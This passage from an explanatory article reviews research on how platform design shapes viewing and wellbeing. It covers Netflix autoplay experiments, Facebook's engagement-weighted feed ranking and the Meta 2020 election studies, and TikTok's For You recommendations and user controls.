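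The effect is large, equal to about two-fifths of participants' usual daily viewing, but the exact figures are uncertain. To estimate how much viewing normally varies, the researchers took 164 periods, each as long as the study, from the earlier records. Each period overlapped almost entirely with the next, and only about 16 separate ones fit in the six months. The estimate of normal variation, and any significance test based on it, is therefore less precise than it would be with 164 separate periods.

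The records also show what Netflix played, which is not always what people watched. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, and others had it on in the background while gaming or crocheting. With autoplay on, an episode that plays while someone sleeps counts in full, so some of the 21 minutes may be time when no one was watching.

The participants were also an unusual group. Half were between 25 and 34, all mainly used the Chrome browser, and all had volunteered for a paid study. The researchers excluded people who had already turned autoplay off, who may be the ones it bothered most. Those in the treatment group changed the setting themselves, so they could guess its purpose in the study. The study was too short to show whether the effect would last, and it did not measure sleep, mood or what people did with the time they saved.

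### What participants thought of autoplay

Before the study, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Fewer than one in five kept track of how many episodes they had watched. All participants had autoplay on, but 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically.

Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on. One person liked it "so I don't have to move out of my comfortable bed", and others preferred what they were used to. About a third planned to leave it off, and 13% were undecided. One participant said that having to reach for the remote made it easier to notice that they were on their third episode of the evening.

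These answers show why sense of agency is an incomplete measure of a design's influence. Nearly everyone felt in control beforehand, yet changing one default substantially affected their viewing. Participants also gave their opinions without knowing the results, so those who wanted autoplay back may not have realised how much it affected them.

### When longer viewing is worth more, and when it is worth less

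The experiment shows that autoplay lengthens viewing, but not whether the extra time is worthwhile. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically and compares it to a party where a guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl, thinking the guest must love chips, may be making things worse, whereas refilling a bowl of salad would probably be welcome.

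In the model, each viewer has an impulsive self, who reacts only to what is on the screen, and a deliberate self, who considers whether watching is a good use of time. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's judgement as what the person really wants. Applied to a series, the model has four quantities:

- *v* is the value of an episode to the deliberate self, as long as that self still wants to watch.
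- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each episode, that the deliberate self wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an episode hooks the impulsive self, so that the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

A session begins with episodes that the deliberate self wants. There are 1/(1 − *q*) of these on average, and each produces a gain of *v* − *W*. Once the deliberate self has had enough, the person still can't leave until an episode fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) episodes on average, and each one costs *W* because the person gives up something else and gains nothing. The totals are:

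expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected value is negative, the deliberate self decides not to open the service. The table below uses invented numbers, with *W* set to 1.

| Series | *v* | *q* | *p* | Episodes watched | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Holds the viewer's interest for longer | 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
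| Harder to stop | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Much harder to stop | 2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Harder to stop, and better | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Much harder to stop, and better still | 2.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 3.2 |

The second and third series both keep the viewer for five episodes, so a company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart. But compared with the starting point, the second makes the viewer better off and the third makes them worse off.

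In the fourth series, the viewer watches eight episodes and gains nothing overall. If *p* rises further, the expected value becomes negative and the viewer stops visiting, so the average falls from eight episodes to none. Kleinberg and colleagues use this result to explain why people who spend a lot of time on a platform sometimes quit abruptly. If a company kept making its service harder to leave, viewing would rise steadily until people quit.

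The last two rows show that some extra viewing can be worthwhile when a series that is hard to stop watching is also a better one. In this example, the value rises from 4 to 5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to 3.2 when *p* reaches 0.8. Longer viewing can also be worth less without any impulsive behaviour. If writers stretch a story so that *q* rises to 0.80 but *v* falls to 1.5, the viewer watches five episodes instead of four, for a value of only 2.5.

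Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that autoplay raises *p* because it gives the deliberate self fewer chances to take over. On this view, the people who turned it off in Chicago mostly missed episodes they didn't really want. But the model leaves out the effort of starting the next episode. Some people may have wanted another episode but couldn't be bothered to press the button, and for them the shorter session was a loss. Viewing records can't distinguish between these explanations.

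Researchers could ask people how long they want to watch and compare their answers with how long they actually watch. They could also ask how satisfied people are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the service is probably both valuable and hard to leave.

The model also makes some debatable assumptions. It gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment unless the deliberate self values it too, although many people watch television to stop deliberating. It also assumes that people can predict whether a visit will be worthwhile, which may not be true of someone who plans to watch one episode every night but watches four.

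### Similar changes to short-video feeds

A short-video feed has far more points than Netflix at which viewers could be asked whether to continue. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) tested two ways of asking them on TikTok's website. One replaced autoplay with click-to-play, so each video stayed paused until the viewer started it. The other replaced infinite scroll with a "load more" button that appeared after a fixed number of videos.

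Twenty people with an average age of 24 used their own TikTok accounts on a tablet in a laboratory. Each person tried the normal feed, the feed with each of the two changes alone, and the feed with both, in varying orders. The researchers interrupted each session after 4 to 12 minutes and asked participants how long they thought it had lasted. Participants also completed an 11-item questionnaire on their sense of agency.

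Click-to-play raised the average agency score from 4.56 to 5.25, a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. "Load more" alone raised it to 4.75, but a rise that small could be due to chance in a group of this size. Combining the changes gave 5.20, no better than click-to-play alone.

On the normal feed, participants overestimated the length of their sessions by about four and a half minutes on average. Monge Roffarello and De Luca suggest this may be because a rapid series of unrelated videos feels busy and fragmented. The average error fell to about three minutes and 20 seconds with click-to-play but did not improve with "load more". Individual estimates varied so widely that these differences are only suggestive. Because the researchers decided when each session ended, the experiment can't show whether either change would make people stop sooner.

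Participants in the TikTok study preferred "load more", even though click-to-play gave them more control. One said the point of opening TikTok was "to let myself be carried along", and that having to start every video would be frustrating. This may be largely because click-to-play would interrupt them so often. With autoplay off, Netflix viewers press a button once per episode. Participants in the TikTok study moved to a new video about every 15 seconds, so click-to-play would require about four taps a minute.

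*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) studied Android users in the United States and Britain in their daily lives for seven days. An app on their phones detected continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes, it randomly chose one of three ways to encourage the person to stop.

The first was a pop-up suggesting a break, which the user could dismiss. The other two used gradual friction, making scrolling steadily less pleasant. In one, black spots slowly covered the screen. In the other, the phone vibrated harder and more often. Both reached full strength after three and a half minutes. When people stopped scrolling, they rated the experience, including how satisfied and in control they felt. The analysis covered 1,294 of these interruptions among 104 people.

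| | Pop-up | Vibration | Black spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to stop | 7 seconds | 28 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Mean time to stop | 2 min 2 s | 1 min 31 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Sense of agency (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The pop-up had the shortest median time to stopping but the longest mean. Half the time, people stopped within seven seconds of seeing it. The spots and vibrations kept getting worse, but anyone who dismissed the pop-up could scroll on undisturbed, and some did so for more than 20 minutes. A clear question therefore seems to work well for people who are ready to stop but to have little effect on those who aren't.

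The pop-up also received the best ratings on average, although designers often assume that people resent abrupt interruptions more than gradual ones. People with low self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibrations, while the two worked about equally well for people with high self-control. More impulsive people rated the pop-up well above the black spots, but this difference weakened when the researchers included participants who had not experienced all three designs.

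Every long session triggered one of the three designs, so the study had no ordinary scrolling for comparison and can't show how much time the designs saved. In about 14% of cases, participants began another long session within five minutes. Some may have been trying to earn more, since the researchers paid for each completed questionnaire. The ratings came only from people who had stopped. The pop-up may also have benefited from resembling reminders that TikTok and Instagram already use. The main analysis left out 110 of the 214 people who finished the week because they had not experienced all three designs, so the results mostly describe people who scroll often and for long periods.

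### The case for convenience

Many viewers have good reasons to like autoplay, even though it now features in legal claims against social media companies. Someone who has already decided to watch three episodes gains nothing from having to decide again before the second and third. A person who is cooking, holding a baby or lying in bed may not want to find the remote. One of the Chicago participants felt no loss of control, saying "I will end the episodes when I want to", even if that meant stopping halfway through one.

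Unlike YouTube and TikTok, Netflix earns its money mainly from subscriptions rather than advertising, as Schaffner and colleagues point out. An extra hour of viewing therefore brings in less money directly, but Netflix still has a reason to encourage long sessions, because people who watch a lot may be less likely to cancel.

These arguments justify offering autoplay, but they don't show that it should be on by default or that five seconds is long enough to decide. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, Schaffner says the countdown hardly gives viewers time to remember why they opened Netflix. The researchers propose a longer countdown, a choice about autoplay when people create an account, or a limit on the number of episodes that play before Netflix asks again. With a limit of three, a viewer could stay in bed for the three episodes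 they had planned to watch, then would have to decide whether to watch a fourth.

They did not test these ideas, but some evidence suggests that people benefit from being able to choose. For *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) built a phone app for watching YouTube and gave it to 46 Americans who wanted to change their viewing habits. Participants used each of three versions for a week. "Explore" opened with recommendations and played the next video automatically, while "Focus" opened with a search box and had no autoplay. The third version let people switch between the two, and generally gave them a greater sense of agency, more satisfaction and a better match with their goals.

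The experiment can't isolate the effect of autoplay, because the versions differed in several ways. Explore was also more distracting than YouTube itself, because the researchers added the word "viral" to every search. But participants who could switch didn't just go back to the more tempting version. They liked being able to search first for what they had come to watch and look at recommendations afterwards.

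## Facebook and Instagram: ranking by predicted interaction, and the 2020 experiments

Facebook's main feed, then called the News Feed, drew heavily on posts from friends, groups and pages that a person had chosen to follow. Facebook could therefore aim to show posts that led people to interact with one another, a target that video services mostly lack. In 2018 it built its ranking around predictions of this interaction and said the change would be good for people's wellbeing. Around the 2020 US election, researchers ran two large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which the same company owns. The first turned off the ranking in participants' feeds, and the second had participants stop using the platform altogether.

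### Why Facebook changed its target

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product managers would aim to help people interact with friends and family, rather than find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for wellbeing than contact with other people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

Internal documents show a second motive. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, because comments, likes and reshares had all declined during 2017 and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave the documents to Congress and the US financial regulator, and *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) was among the first reports on them. An employee explained in a training video why the two motives were compatible: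 "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

### What each interaction was worth

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". It gave points to each kind of interaction, and the ranking favoured posts that seemed likely to earn many of them. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports the values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
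| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it had about five or more different words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz put some event replies at 30 points rather than 15. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

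The formula gave an angry comment as many points as a congratulatory one of the same length. In an invented example, a wedding photograph gets 40 likes and one long comment, for 70 points. A post attacking a politician gets 5 likes, 10 angry reactions and 6 long comments. If these interactions all come from close friends, the post gets 5 + 50 + 180 = 235 points. If they all come from strangers, it gets 70.5 points, still slightly more than the photograph.

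Staff chose these values in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some people's posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how many more posts this would lead those people to write. The points were therefore partly based on what would keep people posting. The surveys suggested that who responded mattered more than how they responded. Many people also put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the person resharing and that person's friends. A reshare with a few words of text still earned 30 points.

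The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites an internal note from 2019 that listed time spent on the feed among the measures that had risen. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Facebook publicly justified the change as a way to improve wellbeing, but neither article reports a test of whether it did.

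### What Facebook's researchers found about anger

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading much further than his company's articles on animals or self-care. One list, about things white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own analysis that November found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the same was true of other popular publishers.

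Facebook data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Other internal memos made the same point about reshared posts.

The ranking may also have changed what people wrote. Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal report in which one Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

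The documents are much better evidence that the formula rewarded provocative posts than that it made users angrier or less happy. A post can attract angry reactions without making anyone more hostile in general, and politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own tone. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

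### How the weights changed

Staff had questioned the weight of five for emoji reactions soon after Facebook introduced it in 2017. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that Facebook cut "angry" to four points in 2018. In 2019 the company considered a larger cut to emoji reactions but dropped the idea at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Facebook reduced "angry" to 1.5 points in 2020, and that September it announced internally that the value would soon be zero. "Love" and "sad" became worth two likes each. Metz found that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

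After the value reached zero, company data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not change.

But angry reactions were a small part of the problem. In the example above, most of the political post's points come from comments, so removing the points for angry reactions lowers its total only from 235 to 185, still far above the photograph's 70. Facebook planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments, but longer insults would still have counted.

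Facebook's ranking promoted posts that seemed likely to attract comments and shares as people reshared them. Tests showed that reducing this boost for posts about health and civic matters limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When a team proposed extending the change, the team's leader reported that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the extension if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions. In August 2021, Facebook began to expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

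The company could also demote an individual post by halving its score. This often worked, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to reach the top of a feed.

### How Meta describes the ranking in 2026

Facebook no longer uses those point values. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, Facebook ranks posts from friends, groups and followed pages much as Instagram ranks posts for its Explore page, with a light model selecting about 500 posts for full scoring. Separate systems supply suggested posts and advertisements. People can choose a chronological feed, but it isn't the default.

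In a longer description, Meta mentions over 100 prediction models. They estimate, for example, whether a person will comment, how many replies that comment will attract, how long the person will watch a video, and whether they would say in a survey that the post was "worth your time". The ranking therefore still uses predicted interaction, along with predicted viewing time and survey answers, but Meta doesn't say how much weight each prediction gets.

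Facebook also chooses short videos that a viewer's close friends have responded to. To identify those friends, it uses two models, described in Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026), that estimate how close the viewer feels to each friend. One is trained on survey answers and the other on interactions.

The feed has changed in other ways since the 2020 experiments. Allcott and colleagues note that Facebook and Instagram have both reduced political content, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents a decline in news visibility. The results below therefore come from older versions of both platforms.

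### Three months without the ranking

Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and colleagues tested the effects of replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. They recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds in August 2020. They randomly assigned those who agreed either to keep the ranked feed or to see the newest posts first. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December, and participants answered up to five surveys about their political views and behaviour.

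People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, as in platforms' own long-running tests. They also liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of the time on competing platforms instead. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. Over three months, that was an extra 2.19 hours on TikTok and 5.63 on YouTube, or about one and a half and four minutes a day.

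The content of the Facebook feed also changed, not always for the better. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what people saw, and posts from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) explains that more posts came from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but political content increased, and the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

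The two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and how warmly they feel towards the other. They also did not differ significantly in how far apart their views on issues were, what they knew about the election, or whether they voted.

Two related trials in the same project reached similar results, and neither detectably affected polarization. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced political news and material from untrustworthy sources. People in this group spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the comparison group. Their daily use was 64% higher than the average American monthly user's, compared with 73% higher for the comparison group. The other trial cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

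Guess and colleagues suggest that three months may be too short for attitudes to shift. They also note that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and shared. The same problem applies to politicians and publishers. If a party had started writing angrier posts because of the ranking, it kept writing them during the trial, and people with a chronological feed still saw them. Researchers who later ran a chronological-feed trial on X suspect that early exposure to an algorithm also changes people's behaviour in ways that last after it is turned off, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026).

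### The emergency changes to the ranked feed

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* During the trial, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of election fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. The comparison group may therefore have seen fewer false claims than usual for part of the trial.

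To estimate the effect of the emergency changes, Bagchi and colleagues used separate Facebook data on views of news articles. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24% after the election. In the trial, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. As a rough calculation, if the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the trial, the share would have been about 22% lower in the ranked feed without them.

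The size of the correction is uncertain. The drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the trial, and lasted until March. Bagchi and colleagues rated the news outlets that articles came from, whereas Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with two or more reports for misinformation. A surge in false claims after the election could also have hidden part of the effect of the emergency changes, so the 24% estimate may be too low.

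Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider that caveat insufficient because the baseline feed changed during the experiment. Their objection mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation. It also makes the null result on polarization less informative about ordinary months, when a chronological feed would replace a ranked feed with fewer safeguards, but it doesn't show that the ranking polarizes people.

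### Six weeks without the platform

The deactivation trial by Allcott and colleagues covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying away for the six weeks before the election, while the others could earn $25 by staying away for only the first of those weeks. The measured effects are therefore those of five additional weeks away. Paying both groups to leave for a while also made them less likely to answer differently because of what they thought the study was for.

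Most people kept to the agreement. During those five weeks, 15% to 20% of the deactivation groups used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the comparison groups. The researchers adjusted for this, so the table shows the effects of leaving completely. Positive numbers mean people felt better.

| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on that platform | 37 minutes less | 20 minutes less |
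| Daily time on all phone apps | 9 minutes less | No significant change |
| Emotional-state index | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
| Depression | +0.039 SD | +0.026 SD |
| Anxiety | +0.028 SD | +0.024 SD |

The evidence is stronger for Facebook. The Instagram effect on the index is statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for the many outcomes the project tested. The effects on anxiety could be due to chance on both platforms. Seven earlier experiments, all much smaller, had found an average improvement of 0.11 SD from leaving social media.

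According to phone records, people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, so their improvement can't have come from going outside or seeing friends more. Something about using Instagram, rather than a phone in general, seems to have made people feel slightly worse. People who left Facebook gained a few minutes offline but moved about three-quarters of the freed time to other apps.

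The effects differed by age and sex. Leaving Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than younger adults. Leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 the most, improving their emotional state by 0.111 SD, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Its effects on the other groups were less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

The result for young women matches a common public worry, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons. When a study examines many groups, some are likely to show a large effect by chance, and the differences between the four age-and-sex groups on Instagram narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial included no one under 18, so it provides no direct evidence on the teenagers the current lawsuits are about.

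The timing may also matter, because the comparison groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse around the election than before or after it. If political posts were the main reason people benefited from leaving, those more involved in politics should have benefited more. The trial found no significant difference between them and others, but there may still have been one.

### What each experiment removes

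A person who deactivates Facebook loses the ranking along with friends' photographs, groups, advertisements, notifications and the habit of checking the app, whereas switching to a chronological feed removes only the ranking. Participants in this trial could still use Messenger.

The 0.060 SD improvement therefore can't be used to estimate the harm from ranking. Comparing oneself with friends could lower mood just as much in a chronological feed. The lack of a political effect in the chronological-feed trial also doesn't show that ranking is harmless to mood, because the trial's main outcomes were polarization, knowledge and political participation.

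A chronological feed changes which posts people see and also makes them use the app less, so if a trial found that it improved mood, either change could be the cause. To separate the two, researchers could add a group that keeps the ranked feed but has a daily time limit set to match the chronological group's average use.

### Meta's part in the research

Both experiments depended on Meta, which sent the invitations and supplied the usage data. Only Meta could change participants' feeds or confirm that they had stayed off Facebook or Instagram. Several Meta employees are co-authors. Meta did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and it could not block publication.

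Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor whom the project appointed as its observer, judged the studies rigorous and transparent. But Iyer also quotes him as saying that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". A company can influence research without altering the results by helping to decide which questions researchers study.

The meaning of the results was also disputed. When the first papers appeared in 2023, Talia Jomini Stroud, one of the two academics who led the project, said the research did not support all of Meta's public statements about it. *Science* published three of the papers under the headline "Wired to Split". According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, Meta and outside researchers asked the journal to add a question mark to the headline, but it declined.

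Bagchi and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the academics had to register their plans in advance, while Meta did not have to register changes to its ranking. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect. A platform that knows it is being studied could improve its feed until the study ends, although Bagchi and colleagues offer no evidence that Meta did so for this reason. They detected the shift only because Meta had shared a dataset of links with researchers. As of September 2024, Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022.

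## TikTok: a feed built from watching behaviour, and how far viewers can steer it

Facebook's feed began with the friends, groups and pages that people had chosen. TikTok's For You feed, which fills the screen when someone opens the app, doesn't need them to choose anything first. It plays one clip at a time, which the viewer can watch or swipe past. TikTok uses likes, comments, shares and follows, but it can also learn a good deal from how long someone stays on each clip, even if they never press a button. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's advice that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

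### How watching becomes a feed

TikTok collects unusually complete data because it shows one clip at a time. Someone who picks one video from a page of YouTube suggestions reveals little about the others, which they may not have noticed. TikTok viewers see at least a moment of every clip, so the system gets a response to each one. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) analysed the viewing histories of 100 TikTok users, who saw an average of 332 clips a day.

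The best-known description of the ranking dates from December 2021, when the *New York Times* reported on an internal document that explained the system to staff. The document named two aims, getting people to come back and keeping them watching, and gave a simplified formula:

score = (P<sub>like</sub> × V<sub>like</sub>) + (P<sub>comment</sub> × V<sub>comment</sub>) + (E<sub>playtime</sub> × V<sub>playtime</sub>) + (P<sub>play</sub> × V<sub>play</sub>)

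Each P is a predicted probability, E<sub>playtime</sub> is the expected viewing time, and each V appears to be a weight. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites the report as one example of the weighted sum that most recommender systems use.

In an invented example, a like has a weight of 10, a comment 20 and each second of viewing 0.1. The last term is the same for both clips, so the scores here omit it. The first clip has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of 8 seconds, for a score of 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. The second has a 3% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of 20 seconds, for a score of 0.3 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.4. The second clip ranks higher, although the viewer is much less likely to like it or comment on it.

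A year later, *Monolith* (Wang, 2022), a paper by engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, described a system that trains such models continuously, using feedback as it arrives. General-purpose software kept training separate from the servers that produce recommendations, so a model could not respond to new behaviour until its next update. The ByteDance system gives every user and item a separate embedding, whereas designs that use less memory let several share one. To limit memory use, it drops outdated embeddings and ignores items that appear too rarely. The engineers also gave up some reliability so that the system could learn faster. The product they name, BytePlus Recommend, is one ByteDance offers to other businesses, so the paper is only indirect evidence about TikTok.

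Even with continuous training, a swipe may not change the next clip. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *SILC*, intercepted the traffic of TikTok's website and found that the server sends an ordered list of about 30 clips at a time, and the site requests another when five to ten remain. A viewer's response to one clip can therefore affect the next list, but probably not the rest of the current one.

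### The American version since 2026

TikTok has not published the current formula for its feed, which may soon exist in two quite different versions. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the American service. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* reports that ByteDance kept nearly 20%, while the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX hold 15% each. Retail TouchPoints reports that the venture is responsible for user data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm, while TikTok's global business keeps advertising and e-commerce.

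The venture said in a press release that it would retrain the algorithm, according to 9to5Mac. The training data will come from American users, but ByteDance keeps the underlying intellectual property. Oracle can audit the algorithm, but can't change it on its own or block updates from ByteDance's technology.

Retraining on different data could change what Americans see even if the code stays the same. Soon after the handover, a reporter for Domino Theory wrote that the algorithm seemed to have broken, but one person's impression is weak evidence of a general change. Most of the studies below use data from before the handover, so they describe the system ByteDance ran.

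### What donated viewing histories show

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) describes a system that lets TikTok users download their histories, remove identifying details and pass the rest to researchers. In all, 347 people donated records of 9.2 million views.

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used these records to separate exploitation (serving a person's known interests) from exploration (testing new ones). They went through each history in order and counted a clip as exploitation if it met any of several conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with a clip the person had recently liked. All other clips counted as exploration. By this measure, 30% to 50% of the first thousand clips served known interests. Likes and follows had the strongest links to personalisation.

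The method can err in both directions, because hashtags are a poor guide to content. Masood and colleagues found two clips tagged #reddye, one about hair and the other about food colouring. A clip on a favourite subject would count as exploration if it had no matching hashtag. It is also hard to tell from real histories which signal caused a recommendation, because people tend to like the clips they watch to the end.

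Masood and colleagues sorted 2.65 million clips into 100 topics without using hashtags, relying instead on embeddings that a model produced from the clips' images and sound. When they showed 22 people two sets of clips, one from a single topic and one from several, the participants identified the single-topic set 85% of the time.

On an average day, TikTok showed each person clips from about 52 topics, but half of their viewing time went to five of them. About four of those five changed from one day to the next, and over six months a person's top five topics took up only 22% of viewing time. A feed can therefore be narrow on a given day but broad over six months. Some of the turnover is probably chance, since a day's 332 clips average only about six per topic, and one long clip could put a topic in the day's top five.

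Masood and colleagues found no sign that liking a clip immediately brings more of the same, as many people believe, whether they looked at the next 10, 50 or 100 clips. The clips just before the like were more similar to the liked clip than those just after. A run of similar clips may make people more inclined to press the button, or the system may move on to something new once it has received a like. The next 10 clips may simply have been on the current list already, but this can't explain the result for 100 clips, which would span several lists. Likes could still slowly change the mix of topics over weeks.

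### Testing "Not interested"

Researchers can test cause and effect more cleanly with automated accounts, or bots. *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026) reports an audit in which bots with different interests watched the For You feed. Clips that matched a bot's interest became much more common, typically within the first 200 videos, while the variety of hashtags fell sharply.

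Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a viewer can reverse this process. They ran bots on the mobile app and assigned each one cooking, fitness or sports betting as its subject. Each bot searched for its subject, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 clips on the For You feed, watching those on the subject in full and skipping the rest within two seconds.

To compare ways of reducing how often a subject appears in a feed, the researchers needed several accounts with the same viewing history. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about one account's viewing, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. When they tested this with cooking clips, the feeds of the original account and its four copies contained statistically indistinguishable amounts of cooking.

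In a first test, cooking clips made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested", about the same as for an account with no history. The accounts that used the "Not interested" button had watched each clip before marking it, so the button affected the feed more than the viewing did.

The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each subject. After 200 clips of skipping or pressing the button, some accounts went back to watching the subject while others continued as before. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the accounts that went back to watching got significantly more clips on the subject than those that didn't.

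| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first 200 clips, watching the subject | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share of first 200 clips, skipping everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| "Not interested" worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| Relapse after skipping | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Relapse after "Not interested" | 2 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

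The button works, but many people may not know about it because it appears only when a viewer holds a finger on the clip or opens the Share menu. The bots also used it far more than most people would, marking every clip on the subject that their classifier recognised, so pressing it three times may not change a real viewer's feed. But real viewers can also watch clips on other subjects, which the bots did not do, and this gives the system something else to show them.

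A relapse in the feed isn't always a fault, because someone who starts watching cooking clips again may have changed their mind and want them back. But bringing back gambling clips in the same way could harm someone who is trying to stop gambling, and TikTok can't tell these two viewers apart by their viewing time.

### Turning personalisation off

EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and researchers have used such options to test how personalisation affects viewers. The European Commission also addressed personalisation in its findings on TikTok.

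In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. They answered daily surveys and sent screenshots of their recorded use. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and felt better able to regulate their use, but enjoyed it less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so the novelty of the change or an unusual second week could explain part of the difference.

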